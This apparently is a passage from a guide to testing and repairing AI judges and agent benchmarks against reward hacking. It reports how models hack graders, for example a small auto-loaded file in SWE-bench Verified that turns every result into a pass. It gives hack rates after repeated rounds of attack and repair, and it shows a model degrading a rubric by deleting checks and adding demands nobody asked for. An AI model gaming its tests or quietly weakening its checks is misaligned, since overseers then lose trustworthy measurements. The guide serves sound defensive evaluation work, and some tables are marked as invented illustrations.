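Most of the improvement in the average came from ordinary training as a judge. The added sentences mattered more for the worst case, which is what a model in training would exploit.

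None of the ten null responses was in the training data, but several closely resemble the added sentences. The judge also rejected punctuation marks and headings in other languages, which is better evidence that the repair generalizes.

Retraining could also have taught the judge to reject good short answers, since the first sentence of an easy solution sometimes contains the answer. The researchers found no sign of this on 2,500 ordinary responses, where both trained versions agreed with GPT-4o 96% of the time. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so a check against human labels would have been stronger.

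Retraining requires a model whose weights the tester can change. The tester can use step-by-step reasoning and majority voting with any model, but these methods lowered false-positive rates for some judges and raised them for others.

The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the most effective defenses against text aimed at the judge are a separate detector and a method that splits the input into unusual pieces. The detector takes a lot of compute, and splitting the input makes the judge worse on ordinary responses.

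### Why one round of patches isn't enough

BenchJack, the tool that found 219 flaws in agent benchmarks, can also help repair them. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each of the ten benchmarks, then ran BenchJack again. The second run found new exploits, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks.

The researchers concluded that the other benchmarks needed a redesign. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the agent's code runs in the same container as the tests that grade it. A nine-line file that the testing software loads automatically can change every result to a pass. A patch can block that file, but code running in the same container can still interfere with the tests in other ways.

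The researchers repeated the cycle of attack and repair on the four benchmarks with sounder designs (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro). After three rounds, the share of hackable tasks had fallen from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no further exploits in those two benchmarks, but a different attacker might.

Zeng and colleagues made the redesign the first step of their repair. Their method works as follows:

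1. Run the reference solution and record which files it changes.
2. Copy only those files from the agent's workspace into a fresh environment, and grade them there.
3. Have one model attack the grading program with its code in view, and have another repair any weakness found.
4. Accept a repair only if a reviewer finds that it leaves the task unchanged, known honest solutions still pass, and a model starting from scratch can still solve the task.
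5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 15 rounds.

GPT-5.6 Luna produced the attacks and repairs, and stronger models tested the result. The table shows Claude Opus 5's performance on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks as a percentage of attempts.

| State of the tasks | Passes when solving normally | Hacks, no help | Hacks, told of known exploits | Hacks, shown the grading code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
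| Grading in a fresh environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After up to 15 rounds of repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| The same without the checks in step 4 | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Moving the grading program blocked most of the known exploits but barely hindered an attacker who could read the program's code. The repair rounds lowered that attacker's success rate to 63%. The rate was 83% after a single repair based on up to 15 collected attacks, with the same checks.

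The last row shows why a tester can't judge a repair by attacks alone. Dropping the checks made the tasks slightly harder to hack but lowered the normal pass rate by about 20 points. One proposed repair passed all 11 saved solutions but failed a new honest one, because it no longer copied a file that the new solution needed.

Even with the checks, the normal pass rate can fall noticeably. On SETA, a set of automatically generated tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. Some of the lost passes may have been unearned, since the normal rate counts every pass, earned or not.

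Zeng and colleagues also report that Opus could originally hack 295 tasks without help, and that 201 of these withstood three new attempts. Three failed attempts are weak evidence about any single task, because the formula for clean runs still gives an upper bound of 63% on the success rate.

### Revising a rubric

A model asked to improve a rubric can make it much worse. Asgari and colleagues measured this with two rates, the share of correct reports that pass and the share of flawed reports that fail. Overall accuracy can hide the problem. One model-written checklist passed only 5.6% of correct security reports but failed 98.6% of flawed ones, so its accuracy would be 89% on a test set where 90% of reports are flawed.

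The researchers first had the model write its own test reports and revise the checklist whenever the checklist's verdict on a report differed from the one the model had intended. The verdicts matched on at least 71 of 72 test reports in every round, yet the checklist still passed only 5.6% of correct reports. The tests didn't reveal this fault because the model had written them to the same mistaken standard as the checklist.

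Showing the model 36 reports with pass or fail labels worked far better. Afterwards, the checklist passed 83% of correct reports and rejected all the flawed ones. The 83% includes reports used for teaching. In the eight test environments that supplied no labels, the checklist passed 75% of correct reports.

Further unsupervised revision undid some of the gain. The table shows two checklists before and after Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed them in four rounds without labels. The last column covers reports that left out a real risk the checklist's author hadn't anticipated.

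| Checklist | Correct reports passed | Flawed reports caught | Unanticipated omissions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 97.2% | 83.3% | 0% |
| After self-review | 5.6% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Revised using labels | 83.3% | 100% | 100% |
| After self-review | 80.6% | 84.7% | 8.3% |

Opus added demands for advice that the task hadn't asked for, and deleted a broad check for missing risks because it seemed vague. Across all revision runs on this task, models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had been the only check to catch some flawed report, and only two had failed a correct report.

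Asgari and colleagues therefore propose treating rubric edits like changes to software. Their strictest rule blocks three kinds of edit: deleting the only check that catches some flawed report, adding a check that fails a correct report, and changing a check that came from a person or labels. With this rule, nine of ten revision runs stayed within five points of their starting quality in environments not used for calibration. The rule mostly prevents damage, so improving a poor rubric still takes labeled examples.

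### Retesting with probes the repair hasn't seen

A repaired metric will usually pass the probe that prompted the repair, so the tester should set aside some other types of probe before the repair begins. New examples of the same type aren't enough. If the repair targets stock openings, the tester could hold back self-praise and requests for full marks.

The tester also has to rerun the sensitivity tests and score some good answers, because a judge can pass every null test by rejecting almost everything. *Checking the Checkers* cites AceMath-7B-RM, a model for checking mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Strict prompts had a similar effect on pairwise judges.

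Suppose the company tries three repairs to stop the medication judge from crediting a sentence that merely mentions "warning signs". The company holds back a second probe, an empty section headed "Warning signs". The table shows invented results for criterion 4 on 100 answers.

| Repair | Keyword sentence credited | Real warning signs credited | Empty heading credited (held back) |
|---|---|---|---|
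| None | 50 | 96 | 47 |
| "Be very strict" | 4 | 71 | 6 |
| "Ignore sentences like this one", with the keyword sentence quoted | 3 | 95 | 44 |
| Criterion reworded to "names at least one specific symptom" | 5 | 94 | 7 |

Someone who ran only the keyword probe would choose the repair in the third row, which hardly helps with the heading. With the strict prompt, the judge handles both probes but misses a quarter of the real warning signs it used to credit. Only the reworded criterion does well on both probes and on the real warning signs.

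If the company uses the heading results to choose a repair, that probe is no longer held back, and the company needs another one for the final check. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) similarly recommends that the final result for any tuned judge be estimated again on data left out of the tuning, with the thresholds set in advance.

### When to repeat the suite

Any change to the judge's configuration can undo a repair. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* cites tests in which the choice of prompt template alone changed judges' resistance to attack by up to 40 percentage points. A new judge model, rubric or prompt therefore requires rerunning the full test suite.

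Testing a new parser takes less compute, because the tester can run it on saved replies without calling the judge again. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes the parser's status and fallback behavior among the things to audit. The fallback matters because code that records an unreadable verdict as "met" would raise the null floor even if the judge stayed the same.

The tester should also run the full suite if rescoring the fixed set of responses shows a shift in scores. The set should include a few null responses of each kind, because otherwise it won't reveal a new weakness to them.

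### What to publish beside the score

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions that a report on an AI judge should answer, such as which model version and prompts the judge used, what its criteria miss and when someone will retest it. Dev and colleagues' harness can produce some of the numbers for such a report, including pass rates with confidence intervals.

The example below uses invented results for the repaired medication judge. The score is now the number of the first six criteria met minus the number of faults, all divided by six. On this scale, the old release threshold of 0.03 becomes 0.05. The dose tests use 100 answers that the judge had marked as giving a correct dose.

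| What to report | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Exact judge version, rubric 2.0, prompt 5, parser 3, one run per answer, tested December 2026 |
| Version B's lead over version A | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.10) |
| Null floor, calculated | 0 |
| Null floor, worst response tested (a request for full marks) | 0.02 (0.01 to 0.03) |
| Mismatched-response baseline | 0.19 (0.16 to 0.22); a pharmacist's marks average 0.17 |
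| Dose verdict unchanged on a plain rerun | 98 of 100 (93% to 99.8%) |
| Invariance: dose verdict unchanged after a paraphrase | 97 of 100 (91% to 99%) |
| Sensitivity: dose rejected when ten times too high | 96 of 100 (90% to 99%) |
| Sensitivity: dose rejected when twice too high | 62 of 100 (52% to 72%) |
| Known failures | Often accepts a doubled dose; still gives some credit for keywords |
| Not tested | Use as a training reward; languages other than English |

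These results support releasing version B if both versions get doses wrong about equally often. If B more often states double the correct dose, the judge will miss many of those errors and B's lead will look larger than it is. A pharmacist should therefore check a sample of doses from both versions before release.
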